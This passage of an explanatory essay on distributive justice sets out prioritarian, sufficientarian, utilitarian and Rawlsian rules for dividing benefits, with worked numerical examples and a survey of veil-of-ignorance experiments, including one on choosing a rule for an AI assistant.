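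Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, derive this head count from a principle that sounds much more like maximin. If everyone is equally well off and then something happens to Alice that makes society worse, no change in Bob's situation can make up for any part of the loss. They add two familiar assumptions, that it doesn't matter which person is at which level, and that people unaffected by a choice have no bearing on it. They prove that anyone who accepts the principle and both assumptions, and can rank every option consistently, must rank options only by how many people have enough.

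The proof shows that the rule can have only two grades of life. Suppose there were three: good, middling and bad. Everyone starts at middling, and Alice falls to bad. By the principle, raising Bob from middling to good cannot then make things better. But if good is a better grade than middling, raising Bob must be an improvement, because Alice stays where she is and doesn't affect the comparison. The contradiction disappears only if there are just two grades, "enough" and "not enough".

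Chambers and Ye apply the rule to goods as well as to well-being. A person might need certain amounts of both food and clean water, so extra food can't make up for dirty water. This version is useful to a foundation that can count wells more easily than it can measure well-being.

But many philosophers who say that people should have enough mean something more complicated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which gains below the threshold come first, with extra weight for the people furthest below it. Gains above the threshold only break ties, and are simply added up. With a threshold of 62, W delivers 500 points below the threshold, three for each person in the bottom group and two for each in the middle group, whose third point is above it. P delivers 800, all to the people furthest below. The foundation therefore chooses P, whereas under the head count it chose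 W with the same threshold.

### Two reasons for helping the poor

If the foundation hands out cash instead, diminishing returns give even utilitarians a reason to favour the poor. Adler and Treich use a common simplification in which well-being rises with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount of well-being. The value of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to spending. A dollar adds 100 times as much well-being for a villager who lives on $500 a year as for a banker who spends $50,000.

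The priority view adds another reason, the villager's lower starting well-being. The table compares the two, setting well-being at zero for an income of $250 a year. The incomes are again invented.

| The other person's yearly spending | Value of a dollar to the villager compared with that person, from diminishing returns alone | The same with priority added (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2 times | 4 times |
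| $5,000 | 10 times | 43 times |
| $50,000 | 100 times | 764 times |

Diminishing returns alone give a utilitarian a strong reason to send cash to the poor. On these figures, a utilitarian would rather send $100 to the villager than to the banker, even if $98 of it were lost on the way. If delivery cost nothing and everyone turned money into well-being equally well, a utilitarian and someone following leximin would distribute a fixed sum in the same way. They would give to the poorest person until she caught up with the next poorest, then to both of them, and so on.

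The two reasons lead to different divisions of money when people differ in how much well-being they get from it. Suppose a man with a disability gets half as much well-being from each doubling of his spending as a woman without a disability does, and they have $30,000 to live on between them. The utilitarian, relying on diminishing returns alone, gives him $10,000 and her $20,000 because that maximizes their total well-being, even though he is the worse off of the two. With priority at e = 1 they would get $15,000 each, and at e = 2, if well-being is zero at $100 a year, he would get about $18,600.

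Diminishing returns also don't affect the choice among W, T and P, because their points already measure the gain itself, as the years of health did for the two drugs.

Broome has questioned whether diminishing returns and the priority view are distinct ideas. If the square roots from the earlier table are called well-being, then adding them up is ordinary utilitarianism, and it ranks the programmes exactly as the priority view did at e = 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that a measure of well-being needs its own justification, independent of the ranking someone wants to reach. The choice of scale changes how much each programme is said to improve people's lives. On the original scale, T does 50% more than P for each person it helps, but on the square-root scale it does only about 7% more. If the original scale describes these people's lives better, then the square roots express a moral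 judgement about whose gains matter more. The reply seems right, but it requires a way to measure how much a life has improved that doesn't already include a view about fairness.

For the same reason, evidence about money cannot determine e. Economists often use the risks people will take with their own incomes to estimate how quickly the value of a dollar falls as people get richer. Adler and Treich warn against confusing that number, which describes what people want for themselves, with e, which describes how to weigh one person against another.

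### How to set the strength of priority

One way to find a value for e is to ask how much waste a person would accept. Adler discusses "leaky" transfers, in which a better-off person loses some well-being and a worse-off person receives only part of it. At e = 0.5, a small transfer from someone at 80 to someone at 40 is worth making if at least 71% arrives. The threshold falls to 50% at e = 1 and 25% at e = 2, so someone who would accept no less than 25% has an e of 2. Utilitarians accept no leak, and followers of leximin accept any leak as long as something gets through and the giver stays better off than the receiver was.

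The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a parent choosing between a suburb, where a healthy child would flourish, and a city, where a second child could get treatment for a serious illness. Derek Parfit, whose 1991 lecture brought the priority view to wide attention, assigned numbers to the children's well-being, which Adler and Norheim reproduce. In the city the healthy child would be at 20 and the ill child at 10, and in the suburb they would be at 25 and 9. The suburb has the larger total, 34 against 30, and also ranks higher at e = 0.5 and e = 1. The city ranks higher only when e reaches about 1.9.

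Many people who feel that the family should move to the city might be surprised by how strong a priority that implies, more than three times the strength at which P overtakes T. Anyone who would choose the city for the family but T for the 300 people cannot justify both choices with a single value of e. They have to give up one choice or explain why the cases differ.

The parasite drug beats the heart drug only if each villager's year gets a weight of more than two. The same method shows how strong a priority for the worse-off that requires. If we treat the gains as small, e must be above 0.5 when the villagers' lifetime well-being is a quarter of the heart patients', above 1 when it is half, and above about 1.7 when it is two-thirds. The foundation therefore needs to know how badly off the villagers are, as well as how much priority it gives the worse-off.

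All of these calculations use ratios, which are meaningful only if the zero is fixed. Suppose the foundation decides the true zero lies 30 points higher, so the groups stand at 10, 30 and 50. The programmes add the same points as before, but at e = 0.5 the scores become 92.0 for W, 80.3 for T and 108.0 for P. The foundation switches from T to P without changing its view about priority. A utilitarian's ranking would stay the same, because moving the zero shifts every total equally.

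Scholars disagree about where to set zero. Under Atkinson's formula, the weight on a tiny gain grows without limit as a person approaches zero, and the formula breaks down below zero. Adler and Treich therefore suggest setting zero at or below the lowest level that anyone could reach under any of the options. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, shows that if the foundation resets the zero for each decision, adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options is better. In his example, Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and someone can give them one point each or give Bob three. With zero at their present level and e = 0.5, one point each is better. If a third option would make both of them 100 points worse off, zero moves down to that level, Ann and Bob start at 100, and giving Bob three points is better.

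Nebel also argues that some lives may contain so much suffering that their well-being is negative, and concludes that Atkinson's formula should be rejected. This objection doesn't defeat the priority view, because other formulas can handle negative numbers. One of them, −exp(−kw), sets the relative weight of two people by the difference in their well-being, so the position of zero doesn't matter. Adler and Treich object that its ranking can change when well-being is measured in different units. Nebel replies that this kind of objection is mistaken, because the formula should take quantities with units attached, as formulas in physics do, and changing the units then leaves the ranking the same.

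Even with a settled zero, a value such as e = 0.8 is hard to explain to a board of trustees. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) notes that it is often unclear in advance which value suits an application. A survey of planning methods, *Operational Research* (2023), describes an alternative in which the decision-maker follows one rule until the resulting loss passes a set limit, then switches to another. In a simplified version, which trustees could at least debate sensibly, the foundation might favour the worst-off unless doing so lowered the total by more than 300 points. P's total is 400 points lower than T's, so the foundation would choose T under that limit and P under a limit of 500.

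The priority given to the worst-off could also change with circumstances. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) develops a rule that gives the worst-off more weight as a society's overall welfare rises and moves closer to the plain sum as welfare falls. The paper compares the move toward the plain sum to the crisis standards that overwhelmed intensive-care units adopt. It also works out the opposite rule, which gives the worst-off more weight as welfare falls. If AI made everyone richer, the first rule would give the people at the bottom more weight than they have now, and the second would give them less.

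## Choosing a rule: arguments for and against priority to the worst-off

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both tested rules for dividing benefits by asking whether people would choose them without knowing their own position in society. Behind this "veil of ignorance", as Rawls called it, nobody can favour the healthy or the rich, because nobody knows whether she will be one of them. Harsanyi argued in papers of 1953 and 1955 that people behind the veil would choose utilitarianism, but Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that they would put the worst-off first.

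### What people would choose behind the veil

In Harsanyi's version, the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and wants the highest expected well-being, which she finds by multiplying each possible level by its probability and adding the results. In the example of programmes W, T and P, which has 300 people, she would expect 64 points under T, 63 under W and about 62.7 under P, so she would choose T. Her expected well-being equals the group's average. If the number of people is the same under every option, the option with the highest average also has the highest total, so her rule matches the total-benefit view.

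Rawls's chooser doesn't know her chances, and Rawls denied that this ignorance gives her a reason to treat every position as equally likely. He thought she should follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. He defended this rule only when the chooser can't reliably estimate probabilities, cares little about getting more than the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could end up in a position she could hardly accept if she chose another option. He believed that the choice of a society's main institutions meets these conditions. A gamble there could end in slavery or religious persecution, and people can't sincerely promise to live by terms they would find unbearable if they ended up at the bottom.

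Harsanyi answered in 1975 with the case of someone choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and a much better one in Chicago. She must fly to reach Chicago in time, and the plane might crash. Under maximin she should stay in New York, because dying in a crash is the worst possible outcome, however unlikely it is. This is a good reason not to live by maximin, but the case doesn't meet Rawls's conditions for using it, since travellers know roughly how rarely planes crash and the better job is worth a lot to her.

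Harsanyi's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that someone who follows maximin behaves as if she were almost certain to be the worst-off person, though the veil leaves her with no idea who she will be. Rawls also relies heavily on the condition that she cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. That is plausible if the minimum is comfortable, but if it is $500 a year, any sensible chooser would want more. The argument for maximin is therefore strongest in a society that can already give everyone enough, which brings the argument close to the sufficiency view.

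Someone could also accept Harsanyi's equal chances but be more cautious than he allows. If she maximises the expected square root of her well-being, she ranks every option exactly as the priority view does at e = 0.5. Harsanyi measured well-being by the gambles a rational person would accept, so he would say the numbers already include all reasonable caution and taking the square root counts it twice. Amartya Sen and others have doubted that a scale built from gambles also measures how good a life is. If it doesn't, choice behind the veil can lead to the total-benefit view, the priority view or something close to maximin, depending on how cautious the chooser is.

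Parfit (2012) raises a more basic objection in *Another Defence of the Priority View*. Suppose a man bears a heavy burden so that many people who are much better off can each gain a little. When he complains, someone replies that he could rationally have accepted this if he had had an equal chance of being anyone. Parfit considers this a poor reply, because the man is asking whether the treatment is wrong, and a self-interested choice behind a veil of ignorance doesn't settle that. Combining self-interest with impartiality was likely to produce something close to utilitarianism, so the veil argument can't add much support for it.

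### Equality and the levelling-down objection

Rawls's "difference principle", a limited form of maximin, says that social and economic inequalities must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Parfit (1995) points out in *Equality or Priority?* that it applies only to society's basic institutions and only alongside equal liberties and equality of opportunity, and that it concerns a typical member of the worst-off group rather than the single unluckiest person.

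Parfit also found that Rawls contradicted himself about cases where some people could gain, the worst-off would lose nothing, and none of the gain could be transferred. In different passages, Rawls implies that this outcome would be worse than equality, just as good, or better. Parfit thinks Rawls's real view was that it would be better, since people behind the veil might turn out to be the ones who gain. On that reading, Rawls is concerned with how badly off the worst-off are, and the gap between people doesn't matter in itself.

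To many egalitarians, the gap does matter in itself. Parfit's best-known objection to them is the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then a natural disaster that took away everything the better-off have above other people, and helped nobody, would improve the world in one respect. By the same reasoning, if some people are blind, it would be in one way better for everyone else to go blind too. Egalitarians needn't recommend blinding anybody, because they can also care about how well off people are, and that can outweigh equality. But the objection is that the blinding would not be good in any respect.

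The priority view avoids this problem because it counts a change in which the better-off lose and nobody gains only as a loss. On this view, a gain to a badly off person matters more because of her own low level of well-being, whether or not anyone else is better off. Parfit compares this to people at high altitude, who would find it harder to breathe even if nobody were lower down.

The priority view can still explain many egalitarian judgements. In Parfit's example, humanity consists of two halves that don't know of each other, one at 100 and the other at 200. Some people think it would be better if everyone were at 140, though the average would fall from 150. Inequality can't harm anyone here, since the halves have no contact, but a prioritarian can say that the 40 points gained at the bottom matter more than the 60 lost at the top. In Atkinson's formula, this requires a fairly strong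 priority, with e at about 1.2 or more.

Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. Parfit thought Temkin's best example was that it would be bad if the worst murderers fared better than the most benign saints, even though this might be bad for none of them. If so, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. In *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept that when everyone is equally badly off, an unfairness has gone, and that this is one good thing about a bad situation. Parfit thought the objection powerful but not decisive.

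The two views differ in practice when a benefit can reach only people who are already doing well. Suppose a company could release a medical AI system that works only in modern hospitals. An egalitarian would count the wider gap against the system even if it made nobody worse off, while a prioritarian would count only the gains. Both could object if the gap gave hospital owners power over others or undermined poorer people's self-respect, because those effects harm people.

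### The case of a single child

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) raise the best-known objection to the priority view itself in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*. They adapted Nagel's story, in which a parent chooses between a suburb and a city with better medical care, to involve only one child. In their later version, the child is Cathy, who is healthy now but has a 50% chance of developing a serious disability. Her parent must choose before knowing whether she will develop it, and cannot move again.

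| | Cathy stays healthy | Cathy becomes disabled | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 39 | 49.5 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 | 50 |

Someone who cared only about Cathy would choose the suburb. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to low outcomes, would choose the city, because raising her low outcome from 30 to 39 counts for more than raising her high outcome from 60 to 70. This holds even if the priority is weak, such as e = 0.2. The prioritarian therefore chooses against the expected interests of the only person affected.

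Now suppose the parent has two children, Ann, who will certainly be healthy, and Ben, who will certainly be disabled, with the same numbers. The prioritarian calculation is the same, but Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the parent has a better reason to choose the city here. If Cathy becomes disabled in the suburb, the parent can tell her that the move gave her the best prospects. Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, point out that the parent would have to tell Ben that they moved to make someone already better off than him even better off. A person can reasonably risk a loss for the chance of a larger gain, but Ben doesn't benefit from Ann's gain.

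Agmon and Hitchens reply that prioritarians can care about other things, including autonomy. If Cathy would choose the suburb for herself, respect for her wishes is a reason to take her there, and no such reason applies to Ann and Ben together. Otsuka and Voorhoeve had anticipated this by making the child too young to have informed preferences. Agmon and Hitchens argue that the well-being numbers must then come from a list of things that are good for anyone, whatever that person values. Many prioritarians don't accept that account of well-being, so the objection doesn't apply to them. This reply seems less helpful in health policy, where planners routinely assume, without asking each person, that being able to walk or see is good for people.

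Another possible reply is that the objection asks too much of the priority view. Thomas Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) argues that giving extra weight to the worse-off is a plausible response to the fact that people are separate. Porter adds that even if the view ignores the unity of a single life, that doesn't clearly count against it as a view about justice between people. Shlomi Segall, in *In defense of priority (and equality)*, also thinks the view survives, but that it must give up some of its opposition to egalitarianism.

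Parfit's own reply uses two strangers, Tom and Ted. One has a well-being of 10 and the other 80, and nobody knows which is which. A helper can raise the worse-off man by ten points or the better-off man by eleven.

| | Worse-off man | Better-off man | Expected well-being of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the worse-off man | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Help the better-off man | 10 | 91 | 50.5 |

Helping the better-off man gives both Tom and Ted better prospects. But Otsuka agrees that the helper should help the worse-off man instead, since one of them is certainly very badly off. Parfit then removes Ted from the story. Tom's chances and possible gains are unchanged, so it's hard to see why the helper should now switch to the option that does nothing for Tom if he is badly off. If Tom could fairly complain about that option with Ted there, he could make the same complaint now.

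This is a good reply for anyone running a large programme. If a million people each face an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of harm, about a thousand will suffer it, and the planner knows this in advance. Her position is more like that of the helper in the case of Tom and Ted than that of Cathy's parent. Cathy's case remains awkward for prioritarians, but it is a poor guide to public policy.

Otsuka presents a case in which one outcome intuitively seems better than another. The priority view can explain why, but egalitarianism apparently can't. In *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, O'Brien (2026) disputes this apparent asymmetry between the two views.

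### Judging prospects or final outcomes

The right choice in Cathy's case, and in Tom and Ted's, depends on what a prioritarian applies the extra weight to. She can apply it to final outcomes, calculating the weighted value of each possible result and then averaging those values by probability. Or she can apply it to prospects, first averaging each person's well-being across the possible results and then giving more weight to people whose averages are low. In Cathy's case, weighting outcomes favours the city, while weighting prospects favours the suburb.

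Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that supports utilitarianism without using a veil of ignorance. It assumes that individuals and society both rank risky options by expected utility, and that society prefers whatever gives everyone better prospects. Society must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, which is the total-benefit view if everyone counts equally. Anyone who rejects utilitarianism must therefore give up at least one of these assumptions. Wlodek Rabinowicz pointed out that prioritarians who judge final outcomes give up the assumption that society prefers whatever gives everyone better prospects. Prioritarians who judge prospects keep that assumption but can no longer rank society's options by expected utility.

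The second course has an odd consequence. In the case of Tom and Ted, helping the better-off man gives both men better prospects, so a planner who judges by prospects would do that. But suppose a sealed envelope contains the name of the worse-off man. Whichever name she read, the planner would change her mind and help him instead. She knows this before opening the envelope, yet she still chooses to help the better-off man. Voorhoeve himself, writing with Marc Fleurbaey, has used this kind of reasoning to argue against always following people's prospects.

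Judging only final outcomes also ignores people's prospects. Suppose Jack and Jill will both die at 40 unless a doctor cures them, and the doctor can cure only one, who will then live to 80. The outcome is equally good whoever is cured, but most people think the doctor should toss a coin, which would give each of them a life expectancy of 60, rather than just pick Jack. Parfit therefore gave some weight to both outcomes and prospects.

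This also lets Parfit answer another point from Otsuka and Voorhoeve. Suppose one treatment would certainly let Jack live to 70, and a riskier one would give him equal chances of living to 60 or 90. The gamble might be just worth taking for him. It seems much less acceptable if Jack bears the risk of losing ten years and Jill, who would also have lived to 70, gets the chance of gaining twenty. Parfit can explain the difference by life expectancy. When Jack takes the gamble for himself, his life expectancy rises to 75. When Jill gets the possible gain, his falls to 65 and hers rises to 80, so the person with the worse prospects bears the risk for the other's benefit. The explanation is convincing, but it makes the priority view harder to use, because a foundation would have to decide how much weight to give prospects as well as how strongly to favour the worse-off.

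### Where each rule looks worst

Rawls acknowledged that it seemed extraordinary for the justice of a billion-dollar gain to the better-off to depend, as it could under maximin, on whether the least favoured gain or lose a penny. He answered that such cases don't arise in a society with equal liberties and open competition, where large gains at the top tend to spread. Harsanyi offered a case that arises more easily. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer. Maximin would give the drug to the cancer patient because he is worse off.

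Rawls replied that he had never meant the principle for small-scale decisions such as a doctor's treatment of patients. That reply protects his theory, but it also means a foundation can't use his argument for maximin to choose between the heart drug and the parasite drug, because that choice is much more like the doctor's decision than like writing a constitution.

The total-benefit view looks weakest when it favors a slightly larger gain for somebody already doing well. A utilitarian who knew that Tom's well-being was at 10 and Ted's at 80 would still give Ted eleven points rather than give Tom ten. Utilitarians can reply that pain is just as bad whoever feels it. This reply has some force, and Parfit called the utilitarian belief plausible before rejecting it.

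Prioritarians have to say how large Ted's gain must be before it outweighs Tom's. At e = 0.5, Ted would have to gain about 25 points to match Tom's ten, and at e = 1 he would have to gain 80. Some people who would readily help Tom over Ted may find 80 points too high, but they have no principle for choosing a figure between 25 and 80.

Sufficiency theorists hope to avoid this question by asking only whether people have enough. Harry Frankfurt, who made the view prominent in 1987, imagined ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, but there are only forty units. If everyone got an equal share of four units, all ten would die, while giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. Frankfurt was arguing against equality, but his example is also an argument against spreading a resource as widely as possible whenever a small share is useless.

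The philosopher Roger Crisp arrived at sufficiency by criticising the priority view. In *Equality, priority, and compassion* (2003), he argues that it can give priority to small benefits for people who are already well off. In his example, fine wine can go to either the rich or the super-rich. A prioritarian has a special reason to favour the rich, since they are worse off, but it is hard to feel any concern for them on that account. Crisp concludes that priority should stop at the level where a compassionate observer would stop being concerned, and he suggests that about eighty years of high-quality life is enough for anyone.

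Any such line causes trouble for people close to it. If the line is at 50 and the aim is to maximise the number of people who reach it, a planner should raise one person from 49 to 50 rather than another from 10 to 49. Giving priority to all gains below the line solves that problem, but then someone at 49 who could gain one point comes before someone at 51 who could gain thirty. Crisp makes an exception for trivial benefits, which requires a second line between trivial benefits and the rest.

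Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) separates two claims that sufficiency theorists tend to make together: that helping people reach a decent minimum is especially important, and that the distribution above that minimum never matters. The first claim is plausible, but the second is much less so. A prioritarian can accept the first by giving large extra weight to gains below the minimum while still giving some priority to the worse-off above it. If the minimum is as high as Crisp's, the second claim would rarely affect a choice in global health, because both the villagers with the parasite and many of the heart patients would be below it.

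### Whether many small benefits can outweigh a large one

A mass AI product typically gives a very large number of people a small benefit. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon used a case to test whether many such benefits can outweigh serious harm to one person. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is receiving very painful electric shocks, but rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Almost everybody agrees that the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

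On Scanlon's account, an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people object to a principle one at a time. Suppose sparing Jones an hour of agony means interrupting a football broadcast for fifteen minutes. Jones can object to being left in agony, while each viewer can object only to missing part of the match. The viewers' objections don't add up to a stronger one, even if there are a billion viewers.

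The priority view gives no such protection, because it adds up everyone's gains after weighting them. Suppose the health assistant from the first example reached three billion people instead of 100 million and still gave each about nine hours of healthy life. It would avert 3 million DALYs, fifteen times as many as the parasite drug. A prioritarian would fund the assistant unless a villager's year counted more than fifteen times as much as a typical user's. If the villagers were half as well off as the users, that would require an e above about 3.9, far higher than the values at which the choice changed in most of the earlier examples. Scanlon would compare one villager's four years with one user's nine hours and choose the drug, however many users there were.

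Parfit thought the priority view could handle such cases. He compared one hell in which fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony with another in which a billion people each suffer for a minute. The second contains more agony in total, about 1,900 years against 1,500, but the first is clearly worse. Prioritarians can explain this by giving much more weight to agony in lives that contain so much of it. Egalitarians can't, because everyone within each hell is equally badly off. But even if each minute of the century-long agony counted a thousand times as much, the second hell would be worse if it held more than about 800 billion people. Anyone who thinks that no number of one-minute agonies could be worse needs something other than ordinary priority weights.

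Refusing to add up benefits at all would be too extreme. If a doctor can save one person's life or save a thousand others from paralysis, the thousand surely count for something together. Voorhoeve proposed a middle way in 2014, in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* Smaller claims count, and add up, only if they are serious enough compared with the largest claim at stake. His test is roughly whether a person could permissibly avoid the smaller harm herself rather than save a stranger from the larger one. She could refuse to save a stranger's life if doing so would paralyse her, but not if it would only make her miss part of a football match. On this view paralysis counts against death, while nine hours of health almost certainly wouldn't count against four years.

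The middle way has a logical problem. Suppose enough cases of paralysis outweigh one death, enough lost hands outweigh those cases of paralysis, and so on through slightly lesser harms to headaches. If each comparison is right and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, enough headaches must outweigh a death. Voorhoeve avoids this by accepting that the right choice between two options can depend on which other options are available. Many economists would regard that as a defect in any method for ranking projects, since a foundation might reverse its ranking of two projects when somebody proposes a third that nobody wants.

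Risk causes a further difficulty that matters a great deal for AI. An average gain of nine hours can mean that every user gets nine hours, or that one user in 30,000 gets thirty more years because the assistant spots a cancer in time, while everyone else gains nothing. With 100 million users, about 3,300 people would gain thirty years each. Every user still has a trivial claim if we judge claims by prospects, but those 3,300 have larger individual claims than the villagers if we judge by final outcomes. A foundation that refuses to add up small benefits therefore needs to know how a product's benefits are distributed across its users, not just the average gain.

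### Applying Rawls to AI and to the world

Few of these arguments concern AI in particular, but *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) argues that Rawls's principles already apply to some AI systems. Those principles govern what Rawls calls the "basic structure", the major institutions that assign rights and divide the advantages of living together. Courts use algorithms to assess who should get bail, welfare agencies to decide who is eligible for support, and banks to decide who gets a loan. Gabriel argues that such systems have become part of how these institutions work, so the same principles apply to them.

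Rawls gave two reasons for applying principles of justice to an institution, and Gabriel thinks both apply to these systems. The first is that, without regulation, many separate transactions can add up to inequalities so large that some people must accept whatever terms the powerful offer. A credit-scoring system can speed this up, because people it rates as risky pay more for loans, which makes them more likely to default. The second is that the institution deeply affects people's lives, as a system clearly does when it helps decide who gets food subsidies or housing.

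If Gabriel is right, a welfare system fails the difference principle if it leaves the poorest claimants worse off, however efficient it is. Even if the system improves on the old paper forms, its designers should ask whether another feasible design would do more for the worst-off. Gabriel adds that companies and agencies need a justification that the public could accept, and that their own private goals don't provide one.

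One could object that Rawls judged institutions together, so a government could use the most efficient software and compensate poor people through taxes. Gabriel replies that some inequalities are easier to prevent than to repair. Money may not restore the self-respect of someone an automated system has wrongly treated as a fraud. This reply is persuasive for decisions about benefits and bail, but much less so for software that schedules deliveries, where later compensation could work.

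Gabriel acknowledges that his argument has limits. Search engines and recommendation systems affect people deeply, but he calls the case for extending the full standard to them "somewhat inconclusive". An AI system that looks for new drugs is even further from the basic structure, since it doesn't decide anyone's rights or eligibility. Gabriel's argument could therefore apply to a tool that a national health service uses to decide whom to treat, but not to a foundation's choice of which disease to study.

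Rawls's case for priority to the worst-off is also hard to apply across borders. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (Westerstrand, 2024) applies his principles to every organisation that provides or deploys AI, including private companies, because AI deeply affects people's lives. But Westerstrand accepts Sen's criticism that Rawls's theory fits global questions poorly. AI companies operate under many legal systems at once, including those of undemocratic governments, and no world institution could hold them all to one set of principles.

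Rawls himself opposed a worldwide difference principle. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that richer societies must help poorer ones until they can sustain just or decent institutions of their own, and that the duty then ends. He imagined two countries that start equally rich. One industrialises and saves, the other prefers a slower life, and decades later the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls thought it would be unfair to tax the first to benefit the second. The usual reply is that a child born in the poorer country made none of those choices. This is a good reply, but it supports helping the child more clearly than it supports applying maximin to the whole world.

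Parfit noticed that egalitarians who object to inequality only within a community may favour less redistribution worldwide than utilitarians do, because the largest inequalities are between countries. The priority view has no such boundary, since it depends only on how badly off a person is.

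## What people choose when asked to divide benefits

Harsanyi and Rawls made opposite predictions about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and researchers have since tested those predictions on real people. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiments closest to the question of who should benefit from AI.

### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

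Weidinger and colleagues ran five studies with 2,508 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through an online platform. Each participant played a game with three others in which everyone harvested trees in their own field. Some fields had many trees and others had few. An AI assistant could also harvest trees, and the participant chose whether its rule would be to "collect as many trees as possible", which meant working in the dense fields, or to help the players who were "most disadvantaged at the start of the round". Trees in a participant's own field earned them a bonus of up to £1.50, so the choice could affect their pay. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, while a control group already knew.

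| Study | Recruits | Version of the game | Odds ratio for choosing to help the disadvantaged (veil compared with control) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Basic, with a larger sample | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants steered a figure around a virtual field | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the other players were computer programs | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
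| 5 | 235 | The rules had only the names "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect (p = 0.21) | |

An odds ratio of 2.6 doesn't show what most people chose, because it fits a rise from 10% to 22% as well as one from 50% to 72%. But Weidinger and colleagues write that a majority behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged. A chart in Gabriel and McKee (2023), *How can we build human values into AI?*, puts the share at almost 75%, compared with almost 25% in the control group. These figures are rough. Gabriel and McKee don't name the study behind the chart, and they describe the control group's bar as about half the height of the other, which would put the control group's share at about 37%.

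In the fifth study, participants still saw bar charts of what each rule would do for each player, but not the verbal descriptions. Weidinger and colleagues think that people need a description in words to start reasoning morally. Another possible explanation is that people can tell from the phrase "most disadvantaged" which answer is the kind one. The analysis included only 196 people, so the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

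After the game, the researchers assigned each participant a field at random and asked which rule they would want in another round. This showed whether people would keep a rule that had helped them but would now leave them worse off. Among people in that situation in study 2, 66% of those who had chosen priority for the disadvantaged behind the veil kept that choice, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their position. Of those who had first chosen the largest harvest, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the other group kept that choice. Weidinger and colleagues take this as support for Rawls's idea that people would stand by a choice made behind the veil once it lifts.

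The gap between 66% and 30% comes partly from how the two groups were formed. Many people in the control group who chose priority in a poor field had probably done so for their own benefit, so it's unsurprising that they dropped it in a rich one. The extra round was also hypothetical, so staying loyal to the rule cost nobody money. Studies 4 and 5 found no significant difference in loyalty.

### Fairness or caution

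Someone behind the veil might help the disadvantaged because it is fair, or because she fears getting the worst field herself. Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices and counted who mentioned fairness. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But people gave their explanations after choosing, and some may have cited fairness because it sounds better than fear of losing. Fairness also doesn't easily explain study 4, where participants preferred to help the disadvantaged even when they knew that the other players were programs, which nobody has a duty to treat fairly.

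*Empirical research on ethical preferences*, a review by Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), describes another experiment that separates the two motives more clearly. The economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch let 167 students give up part of a 12-point payoff to raise a lower payoff, but half of what they gave up was lost in the transfer. Students who didn't know whether they or another student would get the lower payoff gave up 3.5 points on average. When nobody else was involved and chance decided whether they got the lower payoff themselves, they gave up 3.1. Caution could therefore explain most of what the average student gave up, though about a third gave up more when another person was involved. Students who knew that they would get the higher payoff gave up only 1.6.

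The veil doesn't always lead people to favour the worst-off, either. In 2019 Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported that it made people favour the greater good in moral dilemmas. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to scarce ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic. Giving the ventilators to younger patients would save more years of life than allocating them "first come, first served". In all these experiments the veil reduces self-interest, but the rule people then choose depends on the case.

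### Groups that could choose a floor

Participants in the tree game had only two options, and one fit both maximin and the priority view. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing mixed rules because they were popular in an older set of experiments.

*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports experiments in which groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland were asked to agree on a rule for distributing income. The main options were to maximise the lowest income, to maximise the average, or to maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income or limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. Each group discussed the rules, usually for about 25 minutes, and tried to reach a unanimous decision by secret ballot. In most of the experiments, a random draw then gave each student an income from a distribution that fitted the group's rule, and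 the students were paid real money based on that income.

Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, 63 (78%) chose the highest average income with a guaranteed floor. Ten chose the highest average alone, as Harsanyi would have expected, and only one chose to maximise the lowest income, the rule closest to Rawls's. In the discussions, students said they didn't want anyone to starve, but worried that too high a floor would remove the incentive to work. North American groups set their floors at about $10,000 to $11,000 a year on average, just above the poverty level of $10,000 used in the experiments. Polish groups set theirs at almost $20,000 on average.

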